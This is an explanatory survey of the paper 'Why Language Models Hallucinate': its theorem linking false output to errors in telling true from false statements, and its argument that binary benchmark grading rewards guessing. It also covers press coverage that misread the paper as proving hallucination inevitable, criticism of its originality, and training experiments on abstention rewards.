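# Reactions to the paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate"

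## What the paper and the blog post argued

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) is an attempt to explain where hallucinations come from and why years of work have not eliminated them. Its authors are Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, all then at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech).

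The paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues is dated 4 September 2025. OpenAI published a blog post for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a day later. It opens with the example of a widely used chatbot that gave three different titles for Kalai's PhD dissertation, all wrong, and also got his birthday wrong. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper online on 22 April 2026 under a new title, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. The new title shifts the emphasis from the origin of hallucinations to the tests that reward them, as does Georgia Tech's own account of the work, *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (November 2026). By then Kalai had left OpenAI and cofounded a safety nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence.

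The paper makes a claim about each of the two stages of building a chatbot. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which assigns a probability to any string of words and can write new text by drawing from those probabilities. Kalai and colleagues claim that pretraining would produce hallucinations even if the training text were flawless. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper argues that this stage fails to remove hallucinations because of how the field scores its tests.

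### From judging statements to generating them

The pretraining half rests on a theorem that connects two tasks: writing statements, and telling true statements from false ones.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* divides a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones, V, and false ones, E, and counts "I don't know" as valid. It assumes that the training text contains only valid statements, although real training text is full of mistakes. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) explain in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, that the assumption is meant to show that a model would err even without bad data to copy.

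Now imagine a quiz. Half of its statements come from the training distribution, so they are true. The other half come from E, each false statement having the same chance of selection. The task is to sort the true from the false, and Kalai and colleagues call it the Is-It-Valid problem. A base model can serve as the sorter with no further training. One looks up the probability that the model assigns to a statement and marks the statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. The theorem then puts a floor under the model's rate of false output:

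err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model, when it generates a statement, generates a false one.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz statements that the sorter gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. It is usually small, since there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration, explained below.

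The factor of two comes from how the quiz mixes true and false statements. The sorter can wrongly accept a false statement that the model rates above the threshold. Such a statement appears on the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice as often. The sorter can also wrongly reject a true statement that the model rates below the threshold. If these statements make up 30% of the training text, they make up 15% of the quiz. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. So nearly all of it is false, which is again about twice the sorter's error.

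That step relied on calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to outcomes and how often those outcomes occur. For example, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. The theorem needs a much weaker condition, stated in terms of δ, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives to the same statements.

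Ordinary pretraining should push δ down because it minimizes cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the training text. If δ is not zero, one can lower the loss by multiplying every above-threshold probability by a single factor and rescaling so that the total is one again. A model with a large δ has therefore not reached even a local minimum. As evidence that pretraining keeps δ small in practice, Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the base model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the model after reinforcement learning is less so.

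In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala points out that the theorem would be false without δ, because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. Such a model gives nearly every true statement zero probability, so it sorts true statements from false ones badly, and 2 × err_iiv is close to one. But it also puts all its probability on a response that is rare in the training text, so δ is close to one too, and the floor drops to about zero. This is why the preprint restricts its claim of inevitability to base models.

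### Birthdays and the singleton rate

The theorem shifts the question to why true and false statements are hard to tell apart, which learning theorists have studied for decades. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model learns from enough text. In an analogy from OpenAI's blog post, an algorithm can learn to label photographs of pets "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm can learn to label them with the pet's birthday, because the picture contains no information about it.

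The paper's main example is people's birthdays. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and no rule connects the name to the date, so a model can't work out a birthday that is missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often birthdays are missing with the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to give wrong dates for at least 20% of birthday facts.

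"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses facts seen once in training to predict errors about facts never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. In Georgia Tech's October 2025 news article *From Socrates to ChatGPT*, Vempala illustrated it with trading cards, saying that if a large fraction of the cards in a collection are unique, the collector is probably still missing a large fraction of the full set. In the same article, Kalai contrasted country capitals, which appear many times in training data and give base models little trouble, with the birthdays of people's pets, which may appear once if at all.

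The exact version of the bound subtracts a few terms. For birthdays it reads

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and N the number of training examples, and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. The 2 in the second term is there because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". With a billion training examples the second and third terms come to about half a percentage point each. A singleton rate of 20% then guarantees an error rate of about 19%, less whatever δ is. The floor is also nearly as high as it could be. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorizes every answer it has seen and, on the rest, abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate comes out barely above the singleton rate at worst. An earlier form of the result, without questions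 or abstentions, is in Kalai and Vempala (2024), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

Besides missing facts, the sorter can fail because the model is too crude for the task. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "She" or "He" that determines the answer comes earlier in the sentence. Kalai and colleagues show that if the two sentences are equally common, the model errs at least half the time. They treat letter counting as the same kind of failure. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models process text in chunks such as "D/EEP/SEE/K" rather than letter by letter. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

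Some answers are also too hard to compute. Nobody can identify the correct decryption of a securely encrypted message without the key, so a calibrated model that offers decryptions will mostly offer wrong ones. The paper lists two more causes without giving a separate theorem for either: questions unlike anything in the training text, and errors the model copied from that text.

### Why guessing pays

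Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain where the base model would have made something up. The second half of the argument, which uses much simpler mathematics, is about why that has not worked well enough.

Most benchmarks use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess can't score lower than an abstention and may score higher. OpenAI's blog post gives the example of a model with no information about someone's birthday. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, and over thousands of questions, guessing moves the model up the leaderboard. In a proof they call trivial, Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also covers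 models that can search the web, for which guessing is still the better strategy when a search finds nothing useful.

Whether this matters depends on how common binary grading is. The paper surveys ten benchmarks, drawn from places that developers watch:

| Where the benchmark appears | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval | None |
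| HELM Capabilities only | Omni-MATH | None |
| HELM Capabilities only | WildBench | Partial |
| Open LLM Leaderboard only | BBH, MATH (level 5), MuSR | None |
| Its own leaderboard | SWE-bench | None |
| Its own leaderboard | Humanity's Last Exam | None |

Nine of the ten evaluations are binary. They include multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench), where a patch either passes the tests or fails them. IFEval, which tests instruction following, is a slightly loose fit because its score combines several pass-or-fail checks. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Abstaining may still score lower there than a flawed answer. The rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations.

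Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues do not accept this as a measure of hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence in each answer would be perfectly calibrated.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes from its survey that building more hallucination tests will not be enough. It contrasts hallucination with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which a single test can cure because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on any other benchmark. Abstaining lowers scores on almost all of them, so a model that does well on a hallucination test tends to do worse on the other benchmarks.

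### Confidence targets

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the scoring of benchmarks that developers already care about and stating the new scoring in each question. Each question would include a confidence target t and instructions to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.

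With a target of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right, answering is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 80%, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 points, so it should answer. The break-even point is 75%, and it always equals t. (The preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds.) A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9, and a target of 0 removes the penalty, which gives binary grading.

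Penalties for wrong answers are old. India's JEE, NEET and GATE examinations use them or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT, and hallucination researchers had tried them too. Kalai and colleagues present their variation as adding penalties to mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, instead of to specialized tests, and stating the confidence threshold openly, which most earlier work had not done. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others, so developers have no agreed way to say which is better. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. The particular thresholds then matter less, and could even be random. Horokh and Rizzo record that by the time of Kalai's MIT lecture in March 2026, an evaluation that states its scoring in the prompt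 was said to have an "open rubric", and one that does not, a "closed rubric".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls for behavioral calibration, in which a model answers when its chance of being right is above the stated target and abstains when it is below. (The preprint reverses this comparison, but Vempala states it correctly in his talk.) The model does not have to give a percentage. An evaluator can check its behavior by running the same questions at several targets and comparing how often it is right and wrong at each.

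In its blog post, OpenAI leaves out the formula and describes the proposal more loosely. It asks evaluators to penalize confident errors more than uncertainty and to give partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty, and it calls this "a straightforward fix". The paper discusses the scheme's limitations at greater length. Sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is, so a biography with one false sentence is scored the same as one with twenty. It also misses other ways of signaling doubt, such as hedging, omitting a detail or asking a question back.

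## Press coverage: inevitable or fixable?

OpenAI's blog post treated hallucination as a fixable scoring problem, and the first news stories mostly followed it. In TechCrunch on 7 September 2025, Anthony Ha asked *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?* (2025). Two days later Euronews published Anna Desmarais's *Why do AI models make things up or hallucinate?* (2025), with a headline that credited OpenAI with knowing the answer "and how to prevent it". The technology site Notebookcheck also reported a cause and a fix. Futurism made the same point more harshly, describing a "grave structural error" in how the whole industry had trained its models. United Nations University's blog post *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* described the persistence of hallucinations as "a measurement problem".

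Computerworld published nearly the reverse on 18 September 2025, in an article by Gyana Swain headlined *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws*. Swain reported that language models "will always produce hallucinations" because of mathematical constraints that better engineering cannot remove, and called this a significant admission from one of the industry's leading companies.

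Other outlets soon repeated the claim that OpenAI had made an admission. Later that month, Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) quoted Swain's opening paragraph and said there was "no way that AI will ever stop" hallucinating. It also quoted The Register as reporting that developers could in theory eliminate hallucinations with an error-free dataset. That contradicts both the Computerworld passage quoted above it and the theorem, which predicts hallucinations even with error-free data. On 20 October, Quinn McKissock's *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI* (2025), a post on the Illinois Institute of Technology's library site, said that hallucinations "are inevitable, even if their frequency can be reduced". McKissock cites the preprint, but the footnote for inevitability cites Computerworld. The post's advice to check facts when using generative AI is sound whether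 or not hallucinations are inevitable.

A similar change happened to a news story in *Science*, which the Slashdot user sciencehabit posted as *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*. The story opens by explaining that models can never be all-knowing, then adds "that doesn't mean hallucinations are inevitable", because a model could answer that it doesn't know. The New Mexico public broadcaster KRWG (2026) ran a digest of *Science*'s coverage on 13 January that concluded "AI will always be flawed."

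Some outlets gave both readings. Ha's article is mostly about incentives, but it also describes hallucination as a challenge "that will never be completely eliminated", which is Ha's wording, not OpenAI's. The Decoder's headline begins "OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up" and continues "but it could get better at admitting uncertainty".

### Inevitable only for base models

Swain quotes a passage beginning "ChatGPT also hallucinates" and attributes it to the paper, but it comes from OpenAI's blog post. Later in the post, OpenAI lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception and replies, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain."

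In a passage of the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", Kalai and colleagues answer earlier writers who had argued that hallucinations are inevitable. Their counterexample is a machine made of a question-answer database and a calculator. It answers questions stored in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does sums such as 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

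This machine never states a falsehood, so by the theorem it must be badly calibrated. Suppose, for example, that 60% of the training text consists of responses the machine would also give, and the other 40% consists of true answers to questions outside its database. The machine gives those answers zero probability, so using it to sort true statements from false ones would reject them all. Half the quiz comes from the training text, so the rejected answers make up 20% of the quiz, and 2 × err_iiv is 0.4. All of the machine's own output lies above the probability threshold, but only 60% of the training text does, so δ is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The two terms cancel, and the theorem no longer gives a lower bound above zero for the machine's error rate.

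"Badly calibrated" here only means that the model says "I don't know" much more often than its training text does. Behavioral calibration, which the authors want, is a different property that concerns when a model chooses to answer. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), applies this to finished assistants, which "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Vempala also said in his December 2025 talk that nothing prevents post-training from reducing hallucination "all the way down to zero in principle".

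The Computerworld headline misstates the authors' claim. Swain was right that perfect training data would not stop a base model from hallucinating, but ChatGPT is not a base model.

### Misreadings of the theorem

Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, wrote in The Conversation in September 2025 that a model's error rate when writing sentences is at least double its error rate on yes/no questions. Xing wrongly attributed this to mistakes accumulating as the model predicts one word after another.

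The proof treats each statement as a single item with a single probability, however many words it has, so it contains no such accumulation. The factor of two comes from the quiz, which is half true statements and half false ones. If only a quarter of the quiz were true and the model stayed the same, each true statement would appear on the quiz with a quarter of its training probability. The sorter's wrongful rejections would then count four times instead of twice, and its wrongful acceptances one and a third times.

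Kalai and colleagues anticipated the claim that hallucinations come from predicting one word at a time, and responded to it in a passage of the preprint headed "Not merely autocomplete". They argue that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and that statistically this matters no more for a language model than for a person. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, although a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

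Computerworld's own misreading matters more. According to Swain, the lower bounds guarantee that some percentage of an AI system's answers will be wrong, however good the technology gets. The article gives the bound as "at least twice" the misclassification rate and leaves out the terms that the full theorem subtracts. One of those terms is δ, and the database machine avoids the bound because its δ is large. Omitting δ makes a statement about calibrated models look like a law for all models.

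The bound on a base model's error rate also varies with how well the model separates true statements from false ones and, for arbitrary facts, with how many of them appear only once in the training data. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" notes that a base model that perfectly matched the training distribution would make no errors, but would need a prohibitive amount of data.

Swain also lists three factors that supposedly make hallucinations inevitable: facts that are rare in the training data, models too limited for the task, and problems too hard to compute. All three appear in the preprint, but as causes of error in base models. A better model can overcome the second factor, as DeepSeek-R1 did with letter counting, and "I don't know" counts as a valid answer to problems that are too hard to compute.

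OpenAI's blog post includes figures that are difficult to square with a fixed percentage. They come from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions with single correct answers:

| Share of all questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |

The newer model got slightly fewer questions right than the older one, but it made about a third as many errors. It was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so it was far from using the option to abstain well.

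### The case for inevitability

OpenAI does accept in the blog post that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or its ability to search and reason, because the model can't determine the answer to some questions, whether because the information is unavailable or the question is ambiguous. A model asked for an unlisted birthday loses a point if it abstains and almost certainly loses one if it guesses, but only the guess can be a hallucination. Ha may have confused accuracy with hallucination in remarking that hallucinations will never completely disappear.

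A better objection is that the database machine is not much use. Hackaday's *Your LLM Won't Stop Lying Any Time Soon* (2025) compares giving a language model a set of facts to consult with attaching it to an expert system, a program that answers from a curated store of knowledge. The article notes that skeptics might wonder why anyone would bother with the language model if the stored knowledge were good enough. It adds that an earlier AI boom showed such knowledge usually isn't good enough to make a viable product. People use language models for questions that nobody has put in a database, and the database machine in the counterexample can only answer those with "I don't know".

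Older proofs of inevitability don't quite capture this objection. In 2024 Ziwei Xu and colleagues used computability theory to show that for any language model there is some possible world, with its own set of right answers, in which the model makes infinitely many errors. But infinitely many errors can still be a tiny fraction of all answers. Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes. They conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm. Their proof shows that a suitable combination exists, but not that anyone could realistically prepare it.

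Bowen Xu's *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) is the most direct defense of inevitability from the months after the preprint. Xu, a researcher at Temple University, rejects the computability proof, partly because it counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Like Kalai, Xu accepts that a model can avoid hallucinating about impossible or intractable problems by stating that it cannot solve them.

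Xu's argument is about generalization, the use of past examples to answer new questions. When a model contradicts its training data, developers can in principle correct the error because the data are finite. But a model can also extend a pattern to a new case and get it wrong. Xu holds that no amount of data can rule this out in an open world, where neither the tasks nor the future have fixed limits. Xu's example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, but is eventually slaughtered.

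On this view, abstaining doesn't solve the problem, because it would mean giving up generalization. A system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" should be able to work out 1\*2, even though no record contains the answer. Training a second model to catch the first one's errors wouldn't be enough either, because the second model would also be given cases unlike its training data.

This is a good reason to doubt that a generally useful assistant will ever have an error rate of exactly zero, but a weaker reason to expect frequent errors. Working out 1\*2 and inventing a stranger's birthday both go beyond the training data, though only the arithmetic follows a pattern. A model that could tell such cases apart could avoid many hallucinations without losing much of its ability to generalize.

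Whether a model can tell them apart is less certain. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) analyzes a program with limited memory that must report how confident it is that a given item belongs to a set of facts. Although the scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes, the optimal program gives every fact the same high confidence, and gives some false items that confidence too. Any cutoff that rejects those false items therefore rejects all the facts as well. This is an idealized program and not a chatbot, but it shows how a system could be as good as its memory allows and still have no signal for when to abstain.

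Real models do seem to have some information about whether their answers are right. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' internal activations, and their answers to questions about their own knowledge, helped predict whether they were correct. The blog post also argues that knowing one's limits can take less ability than knowing the answer. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when it gets a question in Māori, but a model that knows some Māori has to judge how far to trust itself. A chatbot with broad but patchy knowledge is usually in the second position.

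### Coverage of the *Nature* version

The version in *Nature* more strongly supports the view that hallucination is fixable. In it, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Some of the 2026 coverage barely reflected this. In May, the news site Skila AI (2026) still relied on the preprint and announced that OpenAI had "proved its own product can't be fixed".

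Live in the Future, another small site, did use the *Nature* version to explain GPT-5.5's results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. OpenAI released the model two days after the *Nature* version appeared. GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on the test, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining nearly nine times in ten. The site called this outcome "structurally inevitable", meaning inevitable when developers judge models on accuracy alone. That is much closer to the paper's argument than Computerworld's coverage was, although the paper has no evidence about how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5.

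Vempala, one of the paper's authors, also used the word "inevitable". In Georgia Tech's November 2026 article, he says that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset", and the same article presents open rubrics as an easy way to reduce them. The theorem assumes calibration, which post-training can remove, so his statement is consistent with the talk in which he said post-training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero. A reader who doesn't know this about calibration would probably think he was confirming the Computerworld headline.

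## Criticism that the explanation was old or overstated

Several early readers agreed with the explanation but had heard it before. In *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 review in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto Romero wrote of the claim that training and testing reward guessing, "The idea isn't new." On Hacker News, the commenter ACCount37 thought OpenAI's blog post mostly restated what was "already well known in the industry" but was useful for people outside it.

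Kalai and colleagues had already conceded much of this criticism. OpenAI's blog post says "This idea is not new" about penalizing errors and giving partial credit for uncertainty. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls error penalties "well-studied" and says that others had already realized that binary grading fails to measure hallucination. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues credit the "classic approach" of penalizing errors to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Nature* received their manuscript on 1 July 2025, before the public reaction, so the credit to Chow may not be a reply to critics.

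Chow's paper, published 55 years before "Why Language Models Hallucinate", was about pattern recognition, for example by a machine that reads printed characters. Under Chow's rule, the machine should not classify a character when the probability that its best guess is correct is below a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than no answer. Confidence targets use the same rule.

Other researchers had also applied the idea to training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) credits Godin and colleagues with a 2019 reward scheme for question answering that scored correct answers, errors and abstentions separately. In July 2025, two months before the preprint, Damani, Puri and colleagues made the same incentive argument about training rewards that the preprint makes about benchmarks. They warned in *Beyond Binary Rewards*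 that rewarding only correctness treats abstentions like errors and so encourages overconfident guessing.

### What the authors claimed as new

The preprint of "Why Language Models Hallucinate" makes a narrower claim to originality, saying that its reduction is new to the best of the authors' knowledge. The reduction is a theorem that ties a model's false output to its errors in sorting true statements from false ones. Learning theorists had long used other reductions to show that one task is at least as hard as another.

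The LessWrong post *Paper close reading* (2026) comments on the preprint's abstract and introduction, and its writer stresses that it is not a final verdict. The writer worried that the reduction would be "the trivial one", which sets a threshold on the model's probabilities and uses the result as a classifier. The reduction does work this way, and the proof is short, but a useful bound also depends on choosing the right threshold and on the model being calibrated.

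The 2025 theorem generalizes one Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, which did not cover prompts or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on their framework, points out that the 2024 theorem also has no notion of truth separate from the training data. If the training documents come from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a true one. The 2025 theorem starts from a set of valid statements and a set of errors, so a statement can be valid without appearing in the training text.

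In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues report that frequent examples of "I don't know" in training text would not teach a model to say it whenever it lacks an answer, contradicting what they call a natural conjecture. This is because people write "I don't know" when they lack the answer themselves, and someone writing an obituary usually has the date. A calibrated model abstains as often as those writers do, but otherwise it still produces a date for a person it has no information about.

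Romero considered the paper's main contribution to be its proposal that mainstream benchmarks penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. The preprint acknowledges, though, that Wu and colleagues had already used prompts that told models the penalty for an error.

The criticism that "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is unoriginal is fair for its incentive argument but not for its theorem. The paper's proposal for the main benchmarks is new mostly as a policy, and its value depends on whether benchmark builders adopt it.

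### Whether models can tell what they know

Russ Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, a Substack post subtitled "I don't buy it", objected to the paper's whole approach. Developers train language models to produce fluent language, which can be true or false. Abbott compared a language model to a 3D printer, which can make intricate objects but cannot determine whether they suit a particular function. In his view, rewarding a model for expressing uncertainty is inconsistent with the goal of its training.

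Abbott's argument is close to the preprint's account of pretraining, and takes a central point, that training text carries no true/false labels, from OpenAI's post. The objection is weaker against post-training, in which developers can reward whatever behavior they like. The printer is also a poor comparison, because it has no information about whether a part will fit, while a language model's confidence is at least a rough guide to whether its answer is right.

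*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that calibration isn't enough. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Making that decision requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. The paper cites Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theorem and not the 2025 preprint, but the argument affects both.

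AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, scores on realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still meant withholding about 28% of them. The share became negligible only at 0.95 or above, which no method they knew of had reached on similar questions.

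If they are right, better scoring will help only to a limited extent. An error penalty encourages a model to withhold doubtful answers, but a model that is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones will withhold many good answers too. Yona and colleagues present the limit as a conjecture and acknowledge that better methods might extract more information from models. They also accept part of the incentive explanation, since they think models keep guessing partly because developers are unwilling to lose so many correct answers.

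### Errors that do not come from missing facts

The theory easily explains errors about a birthday that is missing from the training data, but critics pointed to other kinds of errors. The LessWrong writer describes a chatbot that correctly completes the square to solve x² + 2x − 1 = 0, then gets a sign wrong and answers 1 ± √2 instead of −1 ± √2. The writer attributes this mistake to faulty reasoning rather than uncertainty.

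Romero objected that the paper only briefly addresses questions unlike the training data. He gives the example of an altered riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash, a surgeon refuses to operate on the surviving son because "he is my son", and the answer is that the surgeon is the mother. In the altered version the mother dies, so the surgeon is the father, but models that have seen the original many times may answer that the surgeon is the boy's other mother. Romero doubts that hallucinations will fall meaningfully until someone solves the general problem of handling unfamiliar questions. An error penalty wouldn't help with the riddle if the model was confident in its wrong answer.

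On Hacker News, the commenter mannykannot asked whether models are any less certain about programming functions they invent than about real ones. The commenter added that a competent programmer would check whether the function exists, and that this is more useful than giving up with "I don't know". Another commenter pointed to summaries of complex articles that reverse cause and effect, even though the model was given the article.

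"Why Language Models Hallucinate" does cover such errors, including the letter-counting failures, in a category called "poor models". For these, the paper sets a lower bound on the error rate based on how well the best model of the same type could sort valid outputs from errors. A model that is bad at telling real functions from plausible fakes will invent functions, no matter how often the real ones appeared in its training data.

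In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues discuss a case that seems not to fit their own explanation: references to books and articles. Because researchers publicize their work, titles tend to appear on personal pages, in publication servers and in other people's reference lists. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet false references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. They argue that this does not contradict a lower bound, and that poor representation could be the cause, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.

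The reply is consistent but explains less than the birthday argument. For birthdays, one can predict a minimum error rate before testing the model by counting singletons in the training data, and follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns, cited in the *Nature* version, largely support the relationship. The paper offers no comparable way to predict how badly a modern network will represent references or library functions. In practice, people discover such weaknesses by seeing the model's errors.

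### Whether benchmarks cause the guessing

The preprint proves that guessing maximizes a binary score, but it does not measure how much benchmarks affect the models that companies release. Vempala described the work in his talk as "entirely theoretical". In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues add that developers effectively optimize scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. As evidence, they list benchmarks that OpenAI and Google report for their models. This shows that developers pay attention to these tests, but not what they would have built without them. The *Nature* experiment compares scoring methods on existing models and does not train new ones.

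Training experiments come closer to testing cause and effect. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained the same models with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and two different rewards. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The three-way reward gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. These are the averages over four question-answering benchmarks, without access to retrieved documents:

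| Model | Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.1-8B | No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

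Binary training nearly eliminated abstention in both models, and most of the lost abstentions became errors. The pattern was similar when the models could consult retrieved documents. In that setting, Llama's error rate was 47.7% with the binary reward and 18.8% with the three-way reward. This is good evidence that a reward for accuracy alone teaches models to guess.

A three-way reward doesn't always work this well. *KARL* (2026) describes how it can make a model abstain far too much. The training algorithm has the model answer each question several times and rewards each response relative to the others. When the responses are all errors or abstentions, the abstentions get the higher reward, so a model that is often wrong early in training quickly learns to abstain. Once every response to a question is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from them.

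Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence instead of abstaining. Their reward was one point for a correct answer, minus the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer therefore scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the answer.

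The new reward gave almost the same accuracy as a binary reward (62.1% against 63.0%), but reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, binary training widened the gap from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward narrowed it to 0.21. AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.50 to 0.69. The new reward therefore taught the model a good deal about its own reliability, but the model's confidence still separated correct answers from incorrect ones no better than the levels that worry Yona and colleagues.

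A result from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) shows that the highest-scoring strategy does not always predict how a trained model will behave. Its reward for short questions gave one point for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and zero for an error, so a model could earn the maximum score by always abstaining. Yet after training, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of questions in the factual test PopQA and 27.5% in the science test GPQA, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper's explanation is that the model had to change its behavior less if it kept the answers it was confident about.

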